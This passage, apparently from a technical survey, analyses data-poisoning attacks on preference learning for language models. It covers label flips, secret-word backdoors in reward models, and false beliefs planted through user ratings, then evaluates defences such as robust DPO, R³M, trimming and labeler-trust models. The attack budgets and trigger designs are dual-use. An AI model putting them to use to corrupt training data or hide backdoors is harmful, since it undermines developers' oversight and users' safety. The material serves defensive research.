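The shift does not depend on the current policy, which enters only through s, and s cancels. If the policy already agrees strongly with the true label, say with s = 0.9, the true label pushes with strength 0.1 and the false one pushes the other way with strength 0.9. If the policy is undecided, each pushes with strength 0.5. The two strengths always add up to 1, so the shift is λv at every stage of training.

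This identity also shows why random flips do less harm. At the start of training, every implied reward is zero and s is 1/2 for every pair, so the total gradient is −½λ times the sum of all the v's. Flipping a random fraction ε of the pairs adds about ελ times the same sum. The first training step therefore keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, just as the margin did above. An attacker instead picks pairs whose v's add up to a direction she chooses.

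To force a particular target policy, the attacker computes the gradient that the honest data would produce at that policy and looks for comparisons to flip that would cancel it. The loss in this setting includes a quadratic penalty and has a single minimum, so training ends at the target if the gradient there is zero. The features have length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2λ, and cancelling a gradient of length g takes at least g/(2λ) flips.

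She may need many more if the shifts point in different directions. Let B be the length of the longest shift and μ the largest overlap between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K flips can hit the target exactly if

g² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

If g is ten times B, the condition rules out any attack with fewer than 10 flips when μ is 1, fewer than 21 when μ is 0.2, and fewer than 100 when μ is 0. Comparisons about one narrow topic presumably have similar feature differences, so their shifts would largely reinforce each other. A dataset that fails the condition may still be safe.

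The paper's experiments are small, with seven flips among 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset in one test and ten among 401 in another. The flips were chosen first and the target was defined from them, so a successful attack was guaranteed to exist. In the smaller test, the paper's algorithms recovered all seven flips, and the resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the target. An attacker can thus find a small set of damaging flips when one exists. The experiments don't measure how often a small set of flips can reach a harmful target. Checking whether one can is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

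The identity also holds for reward models that are linear in their features. In an ordinary neural network, the shift depends on the current weights, so an attacker could only estimate it for a language model. Defenders can also use the identity, and Yang and colleagues have since built a defence that drops the pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

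Flipping a comparison removes an honest vote and adds a false one, so it shifts the margin twice as much as adding a false comparison. An attacker who can only add comparisons would need 160 false ones to tie a topic split 180 to 20, instead of 80 flips.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse an attacker who knows the whole set-up and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. They prove that, for both RLHF and DPO, this attacker can force a target policy, to within a chosen tolerance, by adding a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

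Yang and colleagues describe this as a proof that the attacker needs that many pairs. But it is an upper bound, which establishes that so many are enough and leaves open whether a better attack could use fewer. Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO. Leaving out the tolerance and some rounding, it is

added pairs ≥ (w / 0.278) × D² − existing pairs,

where w is the weight of a quadratic penalty for moving away from the starting model and D is the distance between the target's weights and the starting model's. With w = 1 and D = 10, the first term is about 360. If the dataset already holds 1,000 honest pairs, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that targets in practice are usually far from the starting model. They also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the target moves further away, but that comparison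 uses the same lower bound and fails for large datasets in the same way.

The vote-counting example suggests that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the amount of honest data on the same topic. An attacker who writes her own prompts can avoid this increase by choosing a topic that has no honest data.

### Backdoors in the reward model and in the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used a secret word to create a topic that only the attacker labels. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds the word to each, and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Honest annotators never use the word, so none of their labels contradict hers on prompts that contain it. The result is a backdoor, meant to leave the trained model behaving safely until someone includes the word in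 a request.

Researchers simulated an attack triggered by a secret word in the prompt. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons of how harmless two answers are, and trained LLaMA-2 reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, reduced how often the smaller model scored the safer answer higher on prompts with the secret word from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On ordinary prompts its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

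The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward model and the behaviour of the language models trained on it.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward accuracy, ordinary prompts | Reward accuracy, prompts with the secret word | Final model's answers to prompts with the secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | Safe |
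| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | Mostly safe |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Mostly safe |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | Mostly safe |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Often harmful |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | More harmful still |

The reward model and the final policy fail at different doses, 0.5% and about 5%. Between 4% and 5%, the reward model's accuracy hardly moves while the policy changes a good deal, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr point to two other factors that grow with the dose, the reward model's confidence in its false rankings and the number of prompts with the secret word during reinforcement learning. The number of prompts matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. A model that starts out fairly safe seldom gives a harmful answer, so it needs many attempts before high rewards can reinforce such answers.

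Other results fit this account. With 3% poisoned data, the attack worked if reinforcement learning made two passes through the prompts instead of one, though less well than with 5% and a single pass. It also worked at 3% when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful subjects. The 13-billion-parameter model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

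The 5% figure depends on how the developer trains the model. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't check the labels. With fresh prompts, the secret word would never come up in that phase, and the backdoor would presumably be harder to plant. But their simulated attacker had to work with prompts and answers that other people had already collected, and an attacker who could tailor prompts to the model might need to poison less of the data. The lower poisoning rate also matters if developers use the reward model directly, for instance to pick the best of several answers, because its false rankings then affect what users see without any reinforcement learning.

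DPO has no separate reward model, but a similar gap appears between the preferences a model learns and the answers it generates. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to teach two models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The poisoning made such answers more common on new prompts, but the preference in the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the answers the models generated. Both models still improved on an ordinary benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

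This may be because the DPO formula bases an answer's implied reward on how much training has raised its probability, rather than on the probability itself. If the starting model would give the poisoned answer once in 100,000 attempts and training makes it ten times more likely, the trained model still gives it only once in 10,000. The trained model can therefore rank the poisoned answer above the honest alternative in a pair but almost never write it.

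Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran two kinds of attack on 22 language models across eight scenarios and found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of the data and the strength of the effect. That seems inconsistent with a policy that stays safe at 4% and turns harmful at 5%. The sharp threshold may be specific to reinforcement learning, or to the few poisoning rates that Rando and Tramèr tested. Fu and colleagues also found that larger models were not always more resilient. A backdoor could respond to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a developer who blocked the original trigger might still have a compromised model.

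### Attacks through ordinary user ratings

The attackers described so far supply or alter data that a developer has set out to collect. Chatbot providers also gather ratings from the public and periodically train on them. A user cannot write the model's answers, but she chooses the prompts and can rate the answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this control is enough to plant false beliefs in the model. Their simulated attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim, then gives a thumbs up each time the claim appears.

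The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and the training method KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. Of 2,000 ratings, 10% were hostile. In a later two-option question about a fictional animal, the model picked the false description 51% of the time, up from 5%, and a variant of the attack raised this to 65%. For a false report about the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

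The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For both the animal and the market report, it went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. The only visible effect in either case came from a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, where 16% of answers contained false content. Few single users could supply that many ratings unnoticed. Insecure code was the exception, as the model switched off a security check on web connections in 60% of its open-ended solutions with 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than contradict what it knows.

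Adding honest data gave little protection. In two-option questions about the market, 100 hostile ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when the researchers mixed in 100 times as many honest ratings as hostile ones. The researchers think honest ratings on unrelated subjects cannot cancel the attack because they push the model in unrelated directions. Likewise, in the topic example, the other 9,800 comparisons did nothing to protect the 200. Adding honest data weakens the effect of a fixed number of hostile labels only if the new data covers the same subject.

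After DPO training on the same data, the model made the false claim about the animal in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers, far below the 51% to 65% under KTO. These results do not support Hillel and colleagues' claim that the attack works comparably well under DPO. The more capable GPT-5 also made the false claim in 43% of trials when prompted in this way, so using a stronger model does not block the first step of the attack. However, the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, and commercial providers may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test.

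### Careless labelers and saboteurs

These attackers are all simulated. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, warn that an annotator with an agenda could label hate speech as acceptable while helping to train a content-moderation system, but their example is hypothetical. They also have indirect evidence of wrong labels in real data. A training method that allows for a few outlying labels beat standard DPO on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, and they infer that both very likely contain a small percentage of corrupted labels. We can't tell from this result whether those labels came from bored annotators or malicious ones.

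Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the labels whether an annotator is hostile or mistaken. Bukharin and colleagues describe a well-meaning but untrained annotator who prefers a household robot that finishes quickly, even if it might damage property. A saboteur who wanted a dangerous robot would give the same answers. User ratings can also do harm when nobody is hostile, since a user who upvotes flattery may simply like it. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback.

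Carelessness leaves a different pattern from targeted sabotage. Suppose a labeler clicks at random on a fifth of her comparisons and otherwise picks the better answer 90% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 82%, the same as if 10% of her answers were flipped at random, and it is equally low on every topic. Now suppose a saboteur is also 90% accurate but reverses her judgement on one topic that makes up 2% of her work. Her overall accuracy is 88.4%, so a manager who ranked the two by that measure would keep her and dismiss the careless labeler.

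The attack with 80 flips assumed that the saboteur could change any label on the topic. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, she sees only her share of them, and hostile labelers would have to supply about 44% of the topic's labels to produce a tie, even if they picked the worse answer every time. Random assignment does not protect against Rando and Tramèr's annotators or Hillel's users in this way, because they write their own prompts.

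## Robust preference learning when labels carry no names

Many preference datasets record which answer won but not who chose it. Without names, a developer cannot check one labeler against another, or notice that a single account supplied every odd label on a topic. She has to assume how some of the labels went wrong. Some methods assume that labels flip at random. Others assume only a limit on how many are false, which fits an adversary better but gives much weaker guarantees.

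### Correcting for random flips

Random label flips shrink the learned reward gaps by a predictable amount, so a developer who knows the flip rate ε can undo the shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this by changing the DPO loss.

Let L be the loss for the true label of a comparison and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The learner doesn't know which is which, but it can compute the loss for the recorded label and for its reverse. Suppose it gives them weights a and b. If the recorded label is true, the total is aL + bL′. If the label has flipped, the total is aL′ + bL. For the average to equal L, the weights must satisfy

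(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0,

which gives

a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and at ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2. On average, the negative weight cancels the false labels' contribution.

Larger weights also amplify chance variation. For log-linear policies with d parameters and n comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall in reward is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), provided the starting model's answers cover the features well. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

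Label smoothing, an older remedy, makes the shrinkage worse. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε, both positive. Suppose honest labelers prefer the better answer 90% of the time and 40% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.4). The better answer then wins 58% of the recorded comparisons, and smoothing fits a share of 51.6%. The better answer's reward should be 2.2 higher than the other's, but the learned gap is 0.32 with plain DPO and 0.06 with smoothing. The corrected loss recovers the gap of 2.2 if there is enough data.

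Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the target reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing.

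The derivation starts by assuming that every label is equally likely to be false, and targeted flips violate that assumption. In the medical example, the careless answer won 50 votes to 10, and ordinary fitting put it ahead by 1.6. If the model learns that topic separately, correcting for 5% random flips treats the 10 honest votes as partly noise and widens the lead to 1.9. Correcting for 20% would make the careful answer's share of the votes −6%. No reward gap fits a negative share, so the careless answer's lead would grow for as long as training continued.

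Yang and colleagues tested robust DPO on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, and gave it the correct flip rate. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and each method's policy, so lower is better. With random flips, robust DPO scored 0.010 and plain DPO 0.041. With targeted flips, robust DPO scored 1.079 and plain DPO 0.289. Correcting for random errors when the errors are targeted can therefore give a much worse policy than making no correction.

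### When some comparisons are likelier to flip

A single flip rate is unrealistic even for honest mistakes, since people err more on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison x its own flip probability ε_x. If p is the probability that an honest labeler would choose the recorded winner, the probability of the recorded label is

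(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p).

A logistic regression estimates the flip probability ε_x from the two answers' lengths, probabilities under the language model, and implied rewards. It uses the average and absolute difference of each quantity, so swapping the answers doesn't change the estimate. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

The result is a loss that largely ignores labels the model finds very implausible. In plain DPO, a recorded label pushes on the policy with strength 1 − p. The new loss multiplies this by

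(1 − 2ε_x)p / [(1 − 2ε_x)p + ε_x].

At ε_x = 0.1, a label that the model gives a 50% chance pushes with strength 0.40 instead of 0.50. A label that it gives a 1% chance pushes with strength 0.07 instead of 0.99, whereas robust DPO would raise the strength to 1.12. The push is zero at ε_x = 0.5 and reverses above that.

Xu and colleagues claim that if the estimates of ε_x are accurate, the learned policy is consistent, meaning it approaches the right answer as data grows. An attacker can make accurate estimates very hard to get. The probability of the recorded label stays the same if ε_x becomes 1 − ε_x and p becomes 1 − p. Mostly honest labels with one reward therefore fit the comparisons on a topic exactly as well as mostly flipped labels with the opposite reward, which is the sign ambiguity again, confined to one topic. The features could resolve it if false labels had a typical length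 or probability, but an attacker can choose pairs that look ordinary on both measures.

### An outlier term for each comparison

R³M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF), a method by Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that most labels are sound and that a few are wrong for arbitrary reasons, including malice. It does not model the cause of the errors. It sets the probability of label i to σ(gap_i + δ_i), where gap_i is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. A large δ_i can account for a label that contradicts the reward, so the reward need not change to fit it.

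If these terms were free, they could explain away every label. The loss therefore adds a penalty c|δ_i| for each comparison, with c between 0 and 1. This is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many terms to exactly zero instead of just making them small. For a given reward, the best value is

δ_i = max(0, log(1/c − 1) − gap_i).

With c = 0.2, the threshold log(1/c − 1) is 1.39. If the recorded winner's reward exceeds the loser's by more than that, δ_i is zero. If it trails by 3, δ_i is 4.39 and the model gives the label a probability of exactly 80%. The label then pushes on the reward with strength 0.2, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. R³M therefore caps the strength of every label's push at c. Evaluating the formula takes little compute, so training takes hardly any longer.

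A cap limits the influence of whichever labels are in the minority. In the medical example, again treated as a separate topic, the ten honest votes are the outliers. At c = 0.2, their combined push cannot exceed 2, so the careless answer's lead grows from 1.6 to 3.2. The cap can help if honest labels on related topics help determine the same reward and outweigh the false ones.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of prompts and answers. With m false labels among n comparisons and q reward values to estimate, the squared error of the estimated reward is at most of order (m + q)/n. This bound approaches zero only if m grows more slowly than n. For example, if m is the square root of n, there are 100 false labels in 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 in a million, so the corrupted fraction falls from 1% to 0.1%. If an adversary controls 5% of the labels, the bound stays above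 a positive constant however large the dataset is.

The theorem also gives no evidence that the outlier terms help. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss that averages over n comparisons, which corresponds to c = 1 in the formula above. A label's push is always below 1, so at c = 1 raising any δ_i adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss. Every outlier term therefore stays at zero, which makes the estimator ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. If the theorem is right, ordinary fitting already achieves this rate.

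The evidence for R³M is therefore experimental. R³M beat standard reward learning on three simulated robots under three models of labeler error. In the first, labelers were often wrong when two clips were nearly equal. In the second, they gave most weight to the end of each clip, and in the third, they chose irrationally. A DPO version also beat plain DPO on Llama-2 7B when Bukharin and colleagues flipped labels at random. None of these experiments tested labels flipped to steer the learner towards a particular reward.

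### Discarding the comparisons that fit worst

To withstand strong contamination of both labels and trajectories, Mandal and colleagues replace ordinary maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which looks for the reward and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. Searching every subset is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons that the current reward explains best.
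2. Refit the reward to those comparisons.

The procedure stops when the likelihood barely improves. It can settle on a solution that is not the best overall, and the proofs allow for that.

A single trajectory with extreme features can dominate a fit even if its label is plausible. As extra protection, the learner splits the data randomly into three parts. It uses the first part to estimate robustly how the features vary. It rescales the second part using that estimate, filters out suspicious points and fits the reward to the rest. It then chooses a policy by running a corruption-robust reinforcement learning algorithm on the third part with the fitted reward.

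The amount of damage that remains depends on data coverage, because an offline learner cannot gather more evidence about a kind of behaviour that its dataset barely contains. Trimming does not help in the medical example, where the adversary rewrote 50 of the topic's 60 labels. Discarding either the 10 honest labels or the 50 false ones makes the topic unanimous, but discarding the honest ones uses less of the trimming budget.

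Under uniform coverage, every direction in feature space appears reasonably often in the comparisons. The two weaker conditions, a low relative condition number and a bounded generalised coverage ratio, mainly require coverage of the behaviour that a good policy needs. Mandal and colleagues bound the learned policy's shortfall in each case. In the table, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, d is the number of features, and the formulas omit other constants. The last two columns show only the part of each bound that depends on ε, using the fourth root for the relative condition number.

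| Coverage condition | Bound on lost reward | ε part at 1% corruption | ε part at 0.01% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd)) × ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Relative condition number | H²d × ε^(1/2) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4) × ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Generalised coverage ratio | H²d^(3/2) × ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Mandal and colleagues write the uniform rate as ε^(1−o(1)), which becomes nearly proportional to ε as ε approaches zero. The extra factor hidden in the o(1) matters a good deal at realistic levels of corruption, because with it the ε term is smaller than √ε only when less than about 1.8% of the data is corrupt.

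The factors in H and d are also large. In a task with ten steps and ten features, the bound for the generalised coverage ratio is smaller than the maximum possible total reward only if ε is below about 0.01%, even with the other constants set to one. The method for the relative condition number also needs a great deal of computation, because the number of times it must run the robust reinforcement learning algorithm grows as d⁵/ε³. With ten features and 5% corruption, that factor alone is 800 million. These results are too loose to certify a particular dataset, but they do establish that the loss shrinks to zero as the corrupted fraction does, which averaging methods cannot guarantee when an adversary can insert extreme trajectories.

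### Removing the comparisons whose flips would matter most

Trim-K is a defence that Yang and colleagues built on the constant gradient shift in log-linear DPO. Before training, the defender scores each of the N comparisons by the length of its gradient shift, λv, discards the K with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. The score measures how much harm flipping a label could do, not whether the label is false, and it does not depend on which answer the data records as the winner.

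Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring ones. The comparison ranked j among these gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − j)/τ), and comparisons outside the top K get a weight of 1. The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring comparison to almost 1 at the cutoff.

The theory compares the gradient after trimming with the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores, and t the next highest. Up to K flips may survive among the N − K comparisons that remain, and they can shift the average gradient by at most Kt/(N − K). Trimming also introduces a bias of its own, because it throws away honest data. Yang and colleagues bound this bias by (S + Kt)/N, which gives a total of

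S/N + Kt/N + Kt/(N − K).

Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is the first term of the closed-form bound for Trim-K. That bound is therefore never smaller than the worst case for plain DPO. For example, if 50 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the others have 0.5, the worst-case shift without a defence is 0.10, while the closed-form bound with trimming is 0.15.

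A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual bias in place of its upper limit. In the same example, this makes the bound 0.026 plus the bias, so trimming improves the worst-case guarantee if the bias is below 0.074. The bias could well be that small if the discarded comparisons resemble the rest. But it depends on the true labels, so a defender without trusted data cannot calculate it.

A small error in the gradient can still cause a large error in the policy. Yang and colleagues bound the policy error by the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss, which is high when the comparisons determine the weights precisely. Trim-K discards comparisons with large feature differences, which contribute most to the curvature. A quadratic penalty for moving away from the starting model restores some curvature, but it also holds the policy back even when the labels are clean.

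The table shows how far each method's policy was from the policy trained on clean labels, in the experiment with 160,000 comparisons and 30% of labels flipped. The "highest-score" attack flipped the labels of the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores. The targeted attack chose flips to push the policy towards the opposite of the one clean labels would have produced.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
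|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best against the highest-score attack because that attack flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K discards. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and the same 0.018 appeared when Yang and colleagues applied Trim-K to clean labels with K left at 48,000. The zeros in the first column come from setting K to zero, which a defender would do only if she knew there was no attack.

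Against targeted flips, trimming alone did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest comparisons that had high scores. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. The scores helped a little, since removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a result about 0.009 worse. But a method designed for shifts in the data distribution, which also penalises movement away from the starting model, did better than either version of Trim-K, with a distance of 0.103.

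The defence can make results worse when the attack is small. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. On Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO scored 0.110 and Trim-K with the penalty scored 0.039, where lower is better. With 5% flipped, the scores were 0.015 and 0.030. In these tests, a developer expecting a few per cent of hostile labels would have been better off with plain DPO, at least against this attacker.

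The choice of K mattered little with the penalty. For a 20% attack on the same dataset, the score with the penalty was 0.039 at K = 0 and 0.036 when K was 32% of the data. Without the penalty, the same increase in K raised the score from 0.074 to 0.089. The guarantee, however, holds only if K is at least the true number of flips.

### Learning online with a budget of flips

An online learner chooses each query using the answers so far, so it can gather more evidence where its estimates are uncertain. The simplest setting is the dueling bandit. In each round the learner picks two options from a fixed list and observes only which one a labeler prefers. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses over all rounds compared with always choosing the best option. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round approaches zero.

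Some work on adversarial dueling bandits keeps the target reward fixed and lets an adversary corrupt the observed preferences. Other work lets an adversary change the preferences themselves from round to round. There may then be no fixed reward to recover, so the learner needs a different goal, such as finding options with a high Borda score, which is the chance that an option beats another option chosen at random.

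Ni and Lai extend the first kind to sequential tasks in which rare disasters matter. In each episode, a labeler compares the learner's new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and the adversary may reverse up to C labels in T episodes. The learner tries to maximise the average reward of the worst fraction α of its trajectories, called conditional value-at-risk. For example, α = 0.1 gives the average of the worst tenth, while α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

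A flipped label is most harmful when the learner knows little about the trajectory. If a vehicle has never tried a mountain road, the first label about one could largely determine how the learner values mountain roads. The algorithm therefore gives a comparison less weight when earlier comparisons cover the new trajectory's features poorly. It fixes the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot influence the weight. This weighting limits the damage from each flip, and the total damage from C flips is at most C times that limit.

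The learner then works out which rewards are still plausible, allowing for both random error and C flips. It follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them, which leads it to try options it is unsure about. When it knows the environment's transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

(d/κ) × √(T/α) + (d/κ) × C/α,

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from noisy comparisons, and the second is the cost of the attack. The table gives their sum for 10,000 episodes, in units of d/κ.

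| Flips (C) | Share of labels | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 316 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 110 | 416 |
| 100 | 1% | 200 | 1,316 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,100 | 10,316 |

Each extra flip adds the same amount to the bound, and that amount is ten times as large when only the worst tenth of outcomes counts. Each flip's contribution is divided by α because an adversary can concentrate its lies on the trajectories in the bad tail. At α = 1, the attack adds no more to the bound than ordinary learning does as long as C is below √T, which is 1% of the labels in this example. Mandal and colleagues report a similar limit, a corrupted fraction of about 1/√T, for some earlier robust algorithms that learn online from numerical rewards.

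If the adversary can flip only a fixed number of labels, the bound on loss per episode shrinks as the run gets longer. At α = 1 and C = 1,000, it falls from 0.11 to 0.002, in units of d/κ, as T grows from 10,000 to a million. If the adversary can instead flip 10% of labels however long the run lasts, the bound never falls below 0.10. The bound is weak in absolute terms. With ten features, κ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and total rewards between −1 and 1, the corruption term alone exceeds the largest possible loss per episode once the adversary flips more than about 0.4% of labels.

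Ni and Lai simulated four attacks and found that the weights consistently reduced regret compared with a robust version of the algorithm that lacked them. The developer still has to supply an upper limit on C, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. If the limit is zero, every comparison gets full weight.

### Assumptions and tolerances compared

| Method | Corruption allowed | What the developer must supply | What the guarantee tolerates |
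|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Random flips at one rate, whatever the content | The flip rate | Any rate below one half, with 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the data; no targeted flips |
| Flip probability for each comparison (Xu and colleagues) | Flips that depend on the comparison | Features that predict flips | Varying flip rates, if the estimates are accurate |
| R³M (Bukharin and colleagues) | A few arbitrary label errors | The penalty c | A number of false labels that grows more slowly than the data |
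| Trimmed likelihood (Mandal and colleagues) | Any change to a fraction ε of comparisons, trajectories included | ε, and data with good coverage | A constant fraction, with a loss that more data does not remove |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | Any K label flips | An upper limit on K | K flips in a log-linear policy, with a closed-form bound no better than having no defence |
| Weighted online learning (Ni and Lai) | Any C label flips, chosen after seeing the true labels | An upper limit on C | About √(αT) flips at little extra cost, then regret in proportion to C |

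## Estimating how far to trust each source

When the records show who supplied each label, a learner can estimate each labeler's reliability instead of one error rate for the whole dataset, even without knowing the correct labels. It fits a reward to everyone's labels, checks how often each labeler agrees with that reward, gives more weight to those who agree more often, and fits the reward again. This works only if the first fit is roughly correct, and most of the method's difficulties come from that condition.

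### Two models of a labeler

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items from the comparisons of crowd workers whose quality varied. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each labeler a probability q of reporting the true preference:

P(A preferred to B) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the reward gap r(A) − r(B). A labeler with q = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with q = 1/2 might as well toss a coin, and one with q = 0 reverses every preference. This is the random-flip model behind robust DPO, except that each labeler has her own flip rate, 1 − q.

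The alternative is a signed trust parameter α, which multiplies the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(αΔ).

An honest labeler has a positive α, a random one has α = 0, and a reversed one has a negative α. The two models differ most on obvious choices. If one labeler has q = 0.9 and another has α = 0.5, then on a pair with a reward gap of 1, the first picks the better option 68% of the time and the second 62%. When the gap is 6, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits someone who slips or lies at a constant rate, and the trust parameter suits someone who makes mistakes mainly when the options are close.

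*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) uses a signed parameter of this kind in GLAD, a model that combines several people's labels for the same image. GLAD sets the probability that labeler i is right about image j to σ(α_i b_j), where α_i is the labeler's expertise and b_j is close to zero for an ambiguous image and large for an easy one. In one test, 20 crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's combined labels matched experts' labels on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added up to 750 labels from simulated adversaries to the original 3,572, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply. GLAD's accuracy held up because the model gave the adversaries negative expertise and flipped their labels.

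### Why a reversed labeler is useful

A labeler who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, as long as the learner knows which is which. If two options start out equally likely to be better, a vote from the reliable labeler makes the option she chose nine times as likely as the other to be better, and a vote from the unreliable labeler does the same for the option she rejected.

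Suppose three honest labelers vote A, A and B, and two reversed labelers both vote B. A simple count favours B by 3 to 2. If the learner discards the reversed labelers' votes, A leads by 2 to 1 and is better with probability 90%. If it inverts those votes instead, A leads by 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 99.9%. Many robust methods filter out bad labels, which would lose this extra evidence.

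Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested several such models on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older. On the original data, the plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the researchers' own signed-trust model ordered 79.21% correctly. The small difference is unsurprising, because the data collectors had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The researchers then added simulated workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side, reversed their answers, or formed a mixture of all three. As the simulated workers grew to 44% of the workforce, the plain model got much worse. Three models with signed trust did best, followed by Crowd-BT.

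### The sign ambiguity

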